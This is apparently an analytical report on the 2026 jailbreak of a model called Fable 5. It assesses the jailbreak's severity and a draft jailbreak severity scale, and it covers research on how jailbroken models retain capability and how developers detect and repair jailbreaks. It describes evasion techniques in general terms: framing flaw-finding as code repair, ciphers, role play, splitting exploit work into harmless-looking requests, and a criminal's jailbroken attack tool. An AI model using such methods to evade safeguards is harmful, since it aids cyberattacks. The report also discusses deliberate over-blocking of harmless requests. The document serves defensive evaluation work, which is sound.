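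The US government had other possible motives for acting, so an overseer in another country could not reasonably infer from the severity of its response that the jailbreak was grave. The administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over a foreign company's access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court, though Sacks denied any connection.

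### The suspected Chinese access

Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He attributed this to one unnamed person and said it was unclear how the White House had learned of the suspected access, which organisation was involved or how it got in.

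The story changed as others repeated it. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, described it as a suspicion that the group had already used the jailbreak Amazon discovered. Albergotti's article does not link the group to that jailbreak. The difference matters because use of the jailbreak would have been evidence that a real attacker benefited from it. Access to Mythos instead raises questions about which customers Anthropic vets and how well it guards its accounts, and someone with direct access to Mythos would have much less need of a jailbreak for Fable 5.

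Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. The suspicion may still be true, since intelligence agencies rarely publish such evidence. But the only public evidence for it is one anonymous source. There is no public evidence that the group used Amazon's technique, so an overseer should give that claim almost no weight.

### The safety margin

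Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's safeguards to block requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic says this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The jailbreak could therefore have bypassed the safeguards without reaching the harm they exist to prevent.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 by how dangerous it appears. Only requests that score 70 or higher could cause real harm, but the developer blocks everything above 30. A user finds a disguise that lowers a request's score by 10 points. A request that would have scored 35 now scores 25 and gets through, but one that would have scored 75 now scores 65 and is still blocked. To get a request that could cause real harm past the classifier, the user would need a disguise that lowers its score by at least 40 points.

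A breach of the margin is therefore weak evidence of danger, because testers would expect to find one whether or not the rest of the defence is sound. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model's protection against serious harm is weak. Skilled testers have a 98 per cent chance of breaching the margin within a few days if the protection is weak, and a 90 per cent chance if it is strong. A breach should raise the overseer's estimate only to about 21 per cent. Suppose instead that the testers obtain something seriously harmful, which has a 60 per cent chance of happening in the same period if the protection is weak and a 5 per cent chance if it is strong. That should raise the estimate from 20 to 75 per cent. These figures are made up, but the second kind of finding counts for more as long as breaches of the margin are common.

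A government that punishes developers for breaches of the margin also gives them a reason to shrink it. If Anthropic had allowed Fable 5 to review code for security flaws, Amazon's researchers would have had no restriction to get around, and the model would have given the same help more readily.

According to Anthropic, all jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by June 30 were minor ones of this kind, and Amazon's involved only routine defensive work. The margin was already in place at launch, though Anthropic could decide after any embarrassing discovery that it fell inside the margin. Anthropic said in its June 9 launch post that it had tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. Customers noticed at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was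 passed from Fable 5 to a weaker model.

However, none of this establishes where the margin ended. Anthropic's diagram of its cybersecurity classifiers puts finding security vulnerabilities, which is what Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got the model to do, in a band of ambiguous requests between the safety margin and the clearly harmful ones. The company can reply that ambiguous requests aren't necessarily harmful, and that it counts a jailbreak that sometimes strays into this band as minor. That is reasonable, but it means a jailbreak can go beyond the margin and still be called minor. The exploit code is harder still to place, because the diagram's example of a clearly harmful request is to build a chain of exploits, and this code was one demonstration for one flaw.

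Developers also move these boundaries, as Anthropic did for biology in August. Anthropic had good reasons, but a boundary that a developer can move is a poor measure of whether that developer has failed. A developer could largely answer this objection by giving a government tester, before release, a sealed list of sample requests, each labelled with its band. When somebody reports a jailbreak, the tester could compare what the jailbreak obtained with the list.

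On the available evidence, the jailbreak fell well short of the serious attacks that worried officials most. It was probably around the outer edge of the margin, and any more exact placement depends mainly on Anthropic's word.

### What weaker models could do

Anthropic tried the tasks from Amazon's report on less capable models, a comparison that doesn't depend on where the company draws its line. It says many of them found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the eight it names. Anthropic had said earlier that other public models could find the flaws without any jailbreak.

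If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep this particular help from attackers. The results are plausible, partly because anyone with the report could repeat the tests and show that Anthropic was wrong. But Anthropic did not publish how many attempts each model needed or how many false leads it produced, and a tool that reports a hundred imaginary flaws for each real one is much less useful to an attacker.

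Others supported the conclusion without repeating the tests. The open letter covered by CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi as able to do similar work. Its signatories use such models professionally, so their opinion is some evidence, but they were generalising from experience. Moussouris, who had read the report, agreed, though she doesn't describe running the other models herself. CAISI and the NSA could have repeated the comparison, but neither has published one.

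A more basic problem with the argument is that Anthropic showed that weaker models could find the flaws in the report, but not that they could find every flaw the same technique would reveal. In Anthropic's Firefox tests with safeguards off, the model behind Fable 5 produced full exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. If a user applied Amazon's technique to a large, carefully maintained program, Fable 5 might repair a flaw that Opus 4.8 would have missed, and so reveal it to an attacker. We can't tell from the known and planted flaws in the report whether this would happen.

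The administration may have been thinking along these lines. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not reach the level Mythos had set. This doesn't answer Anthropic's comparison, which concerned what the jailbreak obtained rather than what the model could do, but it is a sound reason for wanting more tests before dismissing the jailbreak.

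Testers could have settled the dispute with fairly little effort. They could have taken serious vulnerabilities discovered after the models' training, given Fable 5 the affected code using Amazon's technique, and given Opus 4.8 the same code with a plain request. If Fable 5 had found many more of the vulnerabilities, that would have shown that the jailbreak gave real uplift.

### How far the technique might extend

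A jailbreak that unblocks only a few kinds of task can still work on many targets. Anthropic calls this one narrow because it unblocked one behaviour, but a request to repair code makes sense for almost any program, so the technique might have worked on thousands of them. An attacker could have used it repeatedly to look for weaknesses, but would still have had to write the attacks without Fable 5's help.

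According to WIRED's sources, the NSA's view suggests a broader weakness. They say officials believed that users could disable some of the guardrails and effectively reach Mythos's cybersecurity abilities. If the NSA meant Amazon's technique, it disagreed with both Anthropic and Moussouris about what the technique could do. It might instead have found something more powerful in its own tests, or officials might have made a cautious technical answer sound more alarming. The public can't tell which, because the agency has not described what it did.

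A tester can find out how far a technique extends by applying it to increasingly dangerous tasks and noting where it stops working. For this technique, the tasks might progress from repairing a known flaw, through finding an unknown one and writing a reliable exploit for it, to combining several exploits in an attack on a network. Neither Anthropic's account nor Moussouris's includes a test of this kind. Nobody has publicly shown that the technique works beyond the first few tasks, but concluding that it can't would require evidence that somebody had tried.

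In September, Anthropic let every Fable 5.1 user search source code for vulnerabilities. The company presumably would not have done this if it had found that such help was dangerous in June. But by September, defenders had had three more months to use such models to find and repair flaws, so the same task could have been riskier in June.

### What it implies about exploits not yet found

Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within two days of Fable 5's public release. That is strong evidence that other narrow jailbreaks existed, but Anthropic had already said so at launch. The speed is also a little less striking because Amazon was among the first companies to receive Mythos, a very similar model, in April, so its staff had probably had weeks to get to know it.

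Anthropic's testers had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before release. They may have missed this technique, or found something like it and not counted it because they were looking for jailbreaks that would help with serious attacks. Either way, the discovery does not contradict Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

The AI Security Institute's work before the launch is a better guide to universal jailbreaks. Its testers' partial success with multi-step malicious tasks is closer to the harm that matters than anything in the descriptions of Amazon's report. Amazon's report gave overseers little reason for alarm beyond the institute's finding, which they should already have been asking about if such results worried them.

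Amazon found that Fable 5 refused a task under one description and performed it under another, which suggests that its safeguards responded more to the stated purpose than to what the answer would reveal. Other harmful work can also be presented as maintenance or testing, so the finding is a reason to test more such disguises, particularly on dangerous tasks where the answer itself should make the purpose clear.

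On June 12, officials had good answers to few of these questions. Someone who thinks the jailbreak was trivial can still think Anthropic should have paused the model during an investigation. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, concludes that there was no jailbreak at all but that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. A pause of a few days would have harmed customers somewhat, but Anthropic could have ended it at any time, whereas a serious attack can't be reversed. This argument gets weaker as the investigation goes on. It also doesn't excuse an order without details, because the engineers best able to answer the government's questions had to guess what they were.

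### What the repair achieved

To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks this technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The vagueness matters because, if each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting useful help, an attacker would have an even chance of success within about 70 attempts.

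The 99 per cent figure applies only to the technique in the report, so an overseer can't use it to judge how well the safeguards block other techniques. Anthropic doesn't say how many variants it tried, and a classifier trained on one disguise may or may not recognise another. CAISI's favourable opinion of the safeguards is broader, but the agency hasn't published the tests behind it.

Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, without saying how much more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris points out that defenders do this work every day, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. She had predicted that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic's figures suggest that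 her first prediction was wrong, at least for this technique, but its admission supports the second. She goes too far in arguing that models with such limits are more dangerous than models with no guardrails, because she does not measure how much defensive work the blocks prevented, and the effect on attackers matters too.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. For the flaws in Amazon's report, the fix therefore mostly changed which model would help. It made the public safer only if the technique could also have drawn out abilities that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks. Anthropic says the report exposed no such abilities. If the technique could not have exposed any, programmers face extra false alarms for almost no gain in security.

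## Grading how serious a jailbreak is

The argument over Amazon's finding was largely about how serious it was, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure that. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes the information the researchers obtained as apparently useful for cyberattacks, while Anthropic called it routine defensive work. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

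In late November, Anthropic still described the scale on its page as an early draft, and no other developer appears to have adopted it. Anthropic uses it loosely. In September, its system card for Fable 5.1 listed the same criteria and reported no critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5, but did not grade the individual problems that outside testers reported.

### How the scores combine

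A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes. The first, capability gain (also called uplift), measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners, published exploits and weaker AI models. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. A jailbreak that produces many false leads scores lower because the attacker still needs expertise to sort the real leads from the false ones.

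Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack a technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. In Anthropic's first outline of the scale, a jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low. This axis concerns skill with language models rather than the skill in hacking that capability gain covers, so a jailbreak that only an expert prompter could use might score low here and still score 4 for capability gain.

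Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes separate levels for techniques that are already public, techniques that ordinary red-teaming would find, and techniques that require specialist work and confidential reporting. A public technique gets the full score, while one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping secret, gets 0.

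The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit", and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them, which is how estimates of risk usually combine their parts. Clymer and colleagues, for example, multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. If each point stood for a threefold increase, a jailbreak with three more points than another would be 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, times as serious.

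Adding the scores overstates the risk of a jailbreak that provides no capability gain. A famous jailbreak that works instantly on every hacking task would score high on three axes even if it produced nothing beyond what a search engine finds. Multiplying by a capability gain of zero would give zero risk, but adding zero leaves the total high. Anthropic therefore has a separate rule to stop scoring if capability gain is zero and grade the jailbreak CJS-0. Mitchell reports that one of Anthropic's examples at this level is a database attack copied from common tutorials. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4.

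Graders may raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include an output grave enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and other unfixed jailbreaks that make the risk materially worse when combined with this one. The rule prevents a company from explaining away an embarrassing grade after calculating it, but the company can still give lower scores on the axes in the first place.

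### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, is a critical flaw in Log4j, a logging program built into a great deal of other software. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model and getting it to find this flaw. In December 2021, on Anthropic's assumption that no other tool could have found it, the jailbreak would have given attackers a major advantage and received a serious grade. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the same jailbreak is graded CJS-0, even though the model does exactly the same thing.

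The 2021 version also shows why graders need to be able to raise a jailbreak's level. A jailbreak that let the model find only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth, which would lower its total. But Anthropic gives a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as an example of an output that justifies a higher grade.

A grade therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. In the Log4Shell example, the grade fell because defenders had caught up, but a grade could also fall as the public became less safe. If a rival released an equally capable model with hardly any safeguards, a jailbreak of the better-protected model would give attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, so its grade would drop. The draft doesn't specify whether a rival's model counts as an available tool if an attacker has to jailbreak it first, which matters a great deal because FAR.AI found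 that some leading models were easy to jailbreak.

It seems the low grade would still be correct, because fixing the jailbreak would then protect hardly anyone. But this means that a grade describes how much worse one jailbreak makes things, so an overseer can't use it to judge how dangerous the situation is.

### Whether jailbroken answers are good enough to use

Capability gain also depends on the quality of the answers. Earlier researchers found that complicated jailbreaks made models worse at the task, an effect they called the jailbreak tax. This gave developers some hope that attackers who got past the safeguards would get poor help.

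Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that hope at Anthropic in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, to five Claude models and scored the models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly about biology. Nineteen of the jailbreaks disguised the questions with ciphers, and the others used methods such as role play. For each jailbreak and set of questions, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score.

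The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its normal score when jailbroken. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.6 with its reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7 per cent. In percentage points, the losses were 20.4 and 7.1. Stronger models lost less partly because they are better at decoding ciphers, including several that Haiku could not read at all. When jailbreaks did not use ciphers, every model except Haiku lost less than a tenth of its score.

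A jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning also beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets. An attacker can therefore do better with a jailbroken new model than with an older model that answers freely, despite the jailbreak tax.

Attackers also need to get past the safety classifiers. The researchers sent 25 harmful biology requests to each of the three models that had them:

| Jailbreak | Requests that got past the classifier | Average loss of capability |
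|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's method | 92–100% | under 5% |
| Closest competitor, on two of the three models | 84% | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | about a third |

Attackers who used ciphers had to choose between evading the classifier and getting good answers. AISI's method leaves the question itself unchanged, so attackers could do both. Versions that were better at evading the classifier produced no worse answers than weaker versions.

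The results are less certain for real attacks. An attacker has no answer key and wouldn't know which of ten ways of asking had worked best. Multiple-choice scores also understate the loss, because guessing among four options already earns about 25 per cent. A model that falls from 65 to 45 per cent has lost under a third of its score but half of its margin above guessing. The loss was also larger on questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary experiment on a multi-step task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40 per cent.

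Despite that last figure, the jailbreak tax may not protect against long cyberattacks. The best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking skill. The size of the loss evidently depends on the jailbreak, and attackers will prefer the ones that reduce the model's skill least. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for leading models should not rely on jailbreaks making the answers much worse, and their advice is more believable because it is inconvenient for their own employer. A grader should rate a jailbreak as less serious because of this loss only after measuring it, which can be done by running the same tasks with and without the jailbreak.

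### Competing definitions of "universal"

Before the CJS scale, testers mostly expressed severity by calling a jailbreak universal or narrow. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75 per cent of its 72 requests in any one domain. AISI uses the word for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests, without a published percentage. Anthropic's biology bounty defines a universal jailbreak as one that reliably produces forbidden answers "regardless of the input prompt", which is much stricter if taken literally. The same jailbreak can therefore get different labels:

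| Invented jailbreak | FAR.AI | AISI | Anthropic's bounty wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 60 of 72 explosives questions, fails in every other domain | Universal | Probably universal | Not universal |
| Answers 48 of 72 questions in each of five domains | Not universal | Probably universal | Doubtful |
| Answers 60 of 72 hacking questions, fails at long hacking tasks | Universal | Doubtful | Not universal |

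The second jailbreak is arguably the most dangerous of the three, but it fails FAR.AI's test because 48 out of 72 is only 67 per cent. The third resembles AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5, which AISI did not call universal. AISI's jailbreak might have passed FAR.AI's test, because FAR.AI's requests include no long tasks.

Anthropic hasn't defined "universal jailbreak" consistently either. Its 2025 definition required answers to most questions within a domain, which would make the first jailbreak in the table universal. An overseer who hears that nobody has found a universal jailbreak should therefore ask how many requests the definition covered, what type they were, and what share of them a jailbreak had to unblock.

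The breadth axis improves on a yes-or-no label because it has intermediate scores, but graders could still disagree about what to count. Amazon's jailbreak could get a much higher breadth score from a grader who counted possible targets than from one who counted the behaviours it unblocked.

### What happened with software scores

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, as an example of the kind of shared standard jailbreaks lack. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* agrees that a common language is useful but warns about how people came to use CVSS. For years, the US government and many companies set repair deadlines mainly by CVSS scores, even though the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer is exposed to the internet. It cites research that found choosing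 repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

Security teams can now also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. It can reportedly cover the same risk as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a decision tree that accounts for more of the circumstances.

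The CJS scale avoids part of this problem, since it starts from what attackers can already do and includes how easily they could find the technique. But it leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is a very different event from the same jailbreak of a model that controls a company's servers. The four axes also don't include whether anyone is using the jailbreak. Anthropic clearly thinks this matters, because its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that somebody is using to devastate power grids or banks. In that case, it promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. The draft doesn't link the lower levels to any deadline or government response.

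### Biological jailbreaks

The CJS scale covers only cyberattacks, and developers don't appear to have published an equivalent for biology. The nearest is the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, a 0-to-10 score from the bounty firm 0DIN. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* lists seven tests, on subjects including anthrax, nerve agents, the misuse of gene editing, two illegal drugs and reproducing *Harry Potter*. Each test measures how much forbidden content the model produces. According to 0DIN, the final score also depends on how many models the jailbreak works on and how easily an attacker can adapt it to other subjects.

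None of these criteria measures uplift, so a jailbreak that obtained only facts available in a public library could still get a high score. The two scales can even move in opposite directions. 0DIN gives a higher score to a jailbreak that works on many companies' models, while on Anthropic's scale the capability gain is smaller if the same help is available elsewhere.

Anthropic's axes would need changes before anyone could use them for biology. Ease of weaponization would have to include laboratory work, which is usually much harder than prompting. Graders can test an exploit by running it, but they can't safely test instructions for a pathogen, so they would depend more on expert opinion. The Log4Shell reasoning is also less reassuring for biology. Once scanners could detect that flaw, owners could find and repair their systems. If instructions for a biological weapon became public, a jailbreak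 that repeated them would add nothing and score zero, but people would be no better protected against the weapon.

### Objections to the grades

Anthropic has published its draft rules for grading cyber jailbreaks, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to do, but it still grades jailbreaks of its own models. The most important decision is whether to score capability gain as 0 or 1, because a 0 ends the scoring. That decision depends on which tools the developer chooses for comparison. Based on its tests of weaker models, Anthropic would have graded Amazon's jailbreak CJS-0, while officials who thought the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's abilities would have scored it far higher.

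The companies drafting the scale with Anthropic don't solve this problem, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell access to AI models. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that is already developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. Its author is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in the suggestion, but the argument for separating the grader from the seller is sound. In the meantime, a developer could publish all four scores and the tools it compared, so that outsiders who disagreed with one score could recalculate the level.

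Discoverability is partly a guess, because nobody knows what criminals or intelligence services have already found. A jailbreak that took a trusted researcher months to find may have taken someone else a weekend. Discoverability also doesn't matter once an attacker has the jailbreak. A secret method that a foreign intelligence service spent months developing would score 0, even though the people most likely to do damage with it could already use it. An overseer who is mainly worried about states should therefore concentrate on capability gain and breadth. Discoverability is more useful for ordinary criminals, since a grader can at least check whether a technique is public and raise the score if it leaks.

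A low grade for one jailbreak is also weak evidence about how serious the next will be. If 30 jailbreaks in a row were graded CJS-1, and later ones came from similar testers, the chance that the next is more serious could still be as high as 10 per cent by the rule of three. Even a much smaller chance can matter. If each level were five times as serious as the one below, a single CJS-4 would be as bad as 125 jailbreaks at CJS-1. The scale was meant to grade jailbreaks, not models, but companies and ministers will be tempted to use it for both.

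Several minor jailbreaks may combine to enable an attack that none would enable alone. One might help an attacker find a flaw, another write the exploit and a third hide the intrusion. Anthropic's rule for linked findings allows a grader to raise the level in such a case, but only if the grader knows about all the jailbreaks. If they affect different companies' models, perhaps nobody knows about all of them. It is also unclear whether the rule can raise the level of a jailbreak whose scoring has already stopped at zero.

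Tests of Fable 5.1 exposed a further gap. The outside firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities, and reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational, without showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. Four of these ten sessions produced a working exploit, all with help from a weaker model. In three, the weaker model assembled the exploit from Fable 5.1's material. In the fourth, which used Log4Shell, Fable 5.1 wrote some parts and ran the script that combined them, while the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack.

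Anthropic's policy allows all of those requests, so arguably there was no jailbreak to grade and the rule on linked findings didn't apply. Anthropic replies that the method took a lot of manual work, and that it expects less capable models to produce comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added nothing and a grade of zero would be right. Anthropic could test this by giving the weaker model the same four tasks on its own, but it reports only its expectation.

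## Detecting and repairing jailbreaks after release

Developers can't find every jailbreak before release, so a model's safety also depends on how they handle those found later. A jailbreak causes harm only if someone finds it, uses it for something dangerous and gets what they need before the developer blocks it. Two models that are equally easy to jailbreak can differ greatly in safety if one developer notices misuse within days and the other takes months.

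### The exposure period

The exposure period is how long attackers can use a jailbreak before the developer blocks it:

exposure period = time to detection + time to repair

Time to detection runs from the first use of the jailbreak until the developer learns of it. Time to repair runs from then until the safeguards block it.

Suppose a jailbreak circulates privately among criminals, and each day one more of them starts using it. Without usage monitoring, the developer learns of it after 60 days, when somebody posts it publicly. With monitoring, the developer notices it after four days. The repair takes five days in both cases.

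| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | 60 days | 4 days |
| Time to repair | 5 days | 5 days |
| Exposure period | 65 days | 9 days |
| Attackers who finish a project that needs 30 days of help | 35 | 0 |
| Attackers who finish a project that needs 2 days of help | 63 | 7 |

Monitoring stops every project that needs a month of help, but seven attackers still finish the two-day project. Faster repair also makes a much larger proportional difference when the developer has monitoring. If repair took one day instead of five, the number of attackers who finish the two-day project would fall from 7 to 3 with monitoring, but only from 63 to 59 without it. An overseer who hears that a developer can fix any jailbreak within a day should therefore ask how long the developer usually takes to notice one.

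Time to detection also depends on how heavily people use the jailbreak. If monitoring has an independent 5 per cent chance of detecting each jailbroken conversation, it has a 64 per cent chance of catching someone who needs 20 conversations but only a 5 per cent chance of catching someone who needs one. The chance of catching the heavier user could be much lower with a universal jailbreak, which may escape the monitoring every time.

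Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) rests on the expectation that non-experts would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make a weapon. The company acknowledges that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. Cyberattacks can also be very fast. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who went from first access to bulk data theft at one software company in hours. No repair would have been quick enough to save that company, but one could have protected later victims.

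### From a first signal to a retest

A developer can learn of a jailbreak from its own monitoring, from a report or from outside intelligence. Besides its offline monitoring, Anthropic pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent lists similar sources: social media, a bug bounty and OpenAI's own traffic on biological subjects. But monitoring misses harmful requests that look ordinary, reports depend on the finder's goodwill, and intelligence firms can't read everything that criminals share privately.

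Monitoring offers many chances to detect attackers, because even a good jailbreak may need adjusting for each new question. In Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, people who already had answers to seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours to get the last one.

The developer next tries to reproduce the jailbreak, and staff can wrongly dismiss a real one. A jailbreak that works one time in five has about a 33 per cent chance of failing five times in a row.

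While engineers work on a lasting repair, they can quickly add an interim block, such as a filter for the jailbreak's wording or a temporary limit on the feature it exploits. This block misses reworded versions and can stop harmless requests that match. The lasting repair is often a classifier retrained on examples of the attack. It should recognise more variants, but it can still miss some and may raise more false alarms, as happened with the classifier Anthropic trained to get Fable 5 back on sale.

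If the developer retests with only the original prompt, it learns only whether that prompt is blocked. Clymer and colleagues suggest making many edited versions of a jailbreak and giving them to different members of the red team. In their example, repairs run every 24 hours, or sooner if a tester has obtained as many answers as a real attacker could use in a day. Without the early repairs, a tester could get every answer sought in the test before the first repair, and repairs would look less useful than they are. Ideally, someone outside the company also repeats the retest. AISI could not do this for GPT-5.5 before its launch.

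A retest should also check whether the repair damaged the model's other behaviour. *PatchBench* (2026) is a collection of confirmed jailbreak failures for measuring such side effects when the repair is made inside the model. It leaves out borderline answers because they make it hard to tell whether a repair has removed the problem. A developer would have the same difficulty with a jailbreak like the one Amazon found, where people disagreed about whether the model's help was harmful.

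The developer can also ban the accounts that used the jailbreak and search past conversations for other accounts that used it. The search can cover only conversations the developer has kept. In the example without monitoring, a developer that keeps conversations for 30 days would have no record of the first 30 days of misuse.

OpenAI tested its enforcement by putting two days of red-teamers' traffic through its normal review, and its staff banned every red-teamer who had been active. This is encouraging, but the red-teamers were testing biological safeguards intensively, which made them much easier to spot than an attacker who asks a few questions from each of several accounts.

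Bans are also less effective when attackers use stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model at a customer's expense. The traffic then appears to come from the key's owner. Anthropic reports that attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks, and that a politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys.

### Blocking a prompt, a technique or a class

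When a developer says it has fixed a jailbreak, the fix may be narrow or broad. In the earlier example of the school quiz, the developer could block the exact paragraph that pupils were sharing, but pupils could get around this by changing a few words. A broader fix would block the technique, such as pretending to be a teacher who needs the answer key, however pupils word it. A still broader fix would block all false claims about who is asking, including ones that no pupil has tried yet.

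Researchers have made good progress on broader repairs. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested six jailbreak techniques on three models, with a classifier checking the requests. They gave the defence one successful example of each technique, had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of it, and retrained the classifier on them. On average, attacks that used the same techniques then succeeded 99.6 per cent less often, and altered versions succeeded 93.6 per cent less often. Without the imitations, the retrained classifier still let through about 12 per cent of attacks, compared with 1.3 per cent with the full set.

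Filters that searched text for patterns also did well against the original techniques, but much worse against altered versions. An overseer should therefore ask what kind of repair a developer made, as well as how quickly. The models in this study are now old, and the altered versions came from researchers who were not trying to defeat the repaired classifier.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor repairs a small classifier, in daily use, that guards its customers' AI systems. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. AI models then take five hours to write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, and checking these takes another three. The system keeps every example the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easier ones,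 and retrains the classifier in about six hours. The process takes 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs a second round of training. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours.

From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little available training text, and staff took over. Some of the threats were new kinds of harmful content rather than jailbreaks. The repairs didn't have to make the classifier more restrictive. Before it was repaired for role-play jailbreaks, the classifier caught 97 per cent of harmful requests in the role-play test but also blocked 67 per cent of harmless ones. Afterwards it caught slightly more of the harmful requests and blocked under 2 per cent of the harmless ones.

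The final classifier also scored between 92 and 97 out of 100 on published attacks that used the same three jailbreak techniques but were not in its training data. The score counts both missed attacks and false alarms. This suggests that the repairs blocked the techniques and not just particular prompts.

However, the 16 to 24 hours do not include the time it takes to notice a threat. A developer may also have only one example of a secret jailbreak rather than 30. Sangfor's system handles only single requests or single exchanges, so the result may not apply to attacks spread over a long conversation. Staff still confirm every threat, partly to stop attackers from corrupting the training with false reports.

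*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that updates itself when it detects unfamiliar prompts. After updating on ten attacks in turn, it blocked every test attack. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on their six main threats, it never adapted to two new kinds of misinformation, because they looked like ordinary traffic and did not set off its detector. A developer with an excellent repair method can still leave a weakness open indefinitely if nothing triggers the repair.

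### Trim's attack tool

A criminal who calls himself Trim became known through his posts on a Russian-language crime forum. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), an article for the security firm Cato Networks, reports that Trim published six techniques for jailbreaking Claude Opus models on March 13, 2026. On June 21, he posted again, offering the first 50 testers free access to a product that scans websites for weaknesses. The product combined Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model GLM-5 with 14 conventional tools.

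Cato published its findings on July 21, 130 days after the first post. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) dates that post to March 31, which would make the gap 112 days. Either way, forum members could read the techniques for more than three months before the public heard of them. A firm that Anthropic pays to watch such forums could have found them much earlier, and perhaps one did. Neither Cato nor Mascellino says whether Anthropic already knew, whether it had banned Trim or whether his techniques still worked. We therefore don't know how long Anthropic took to detect him.

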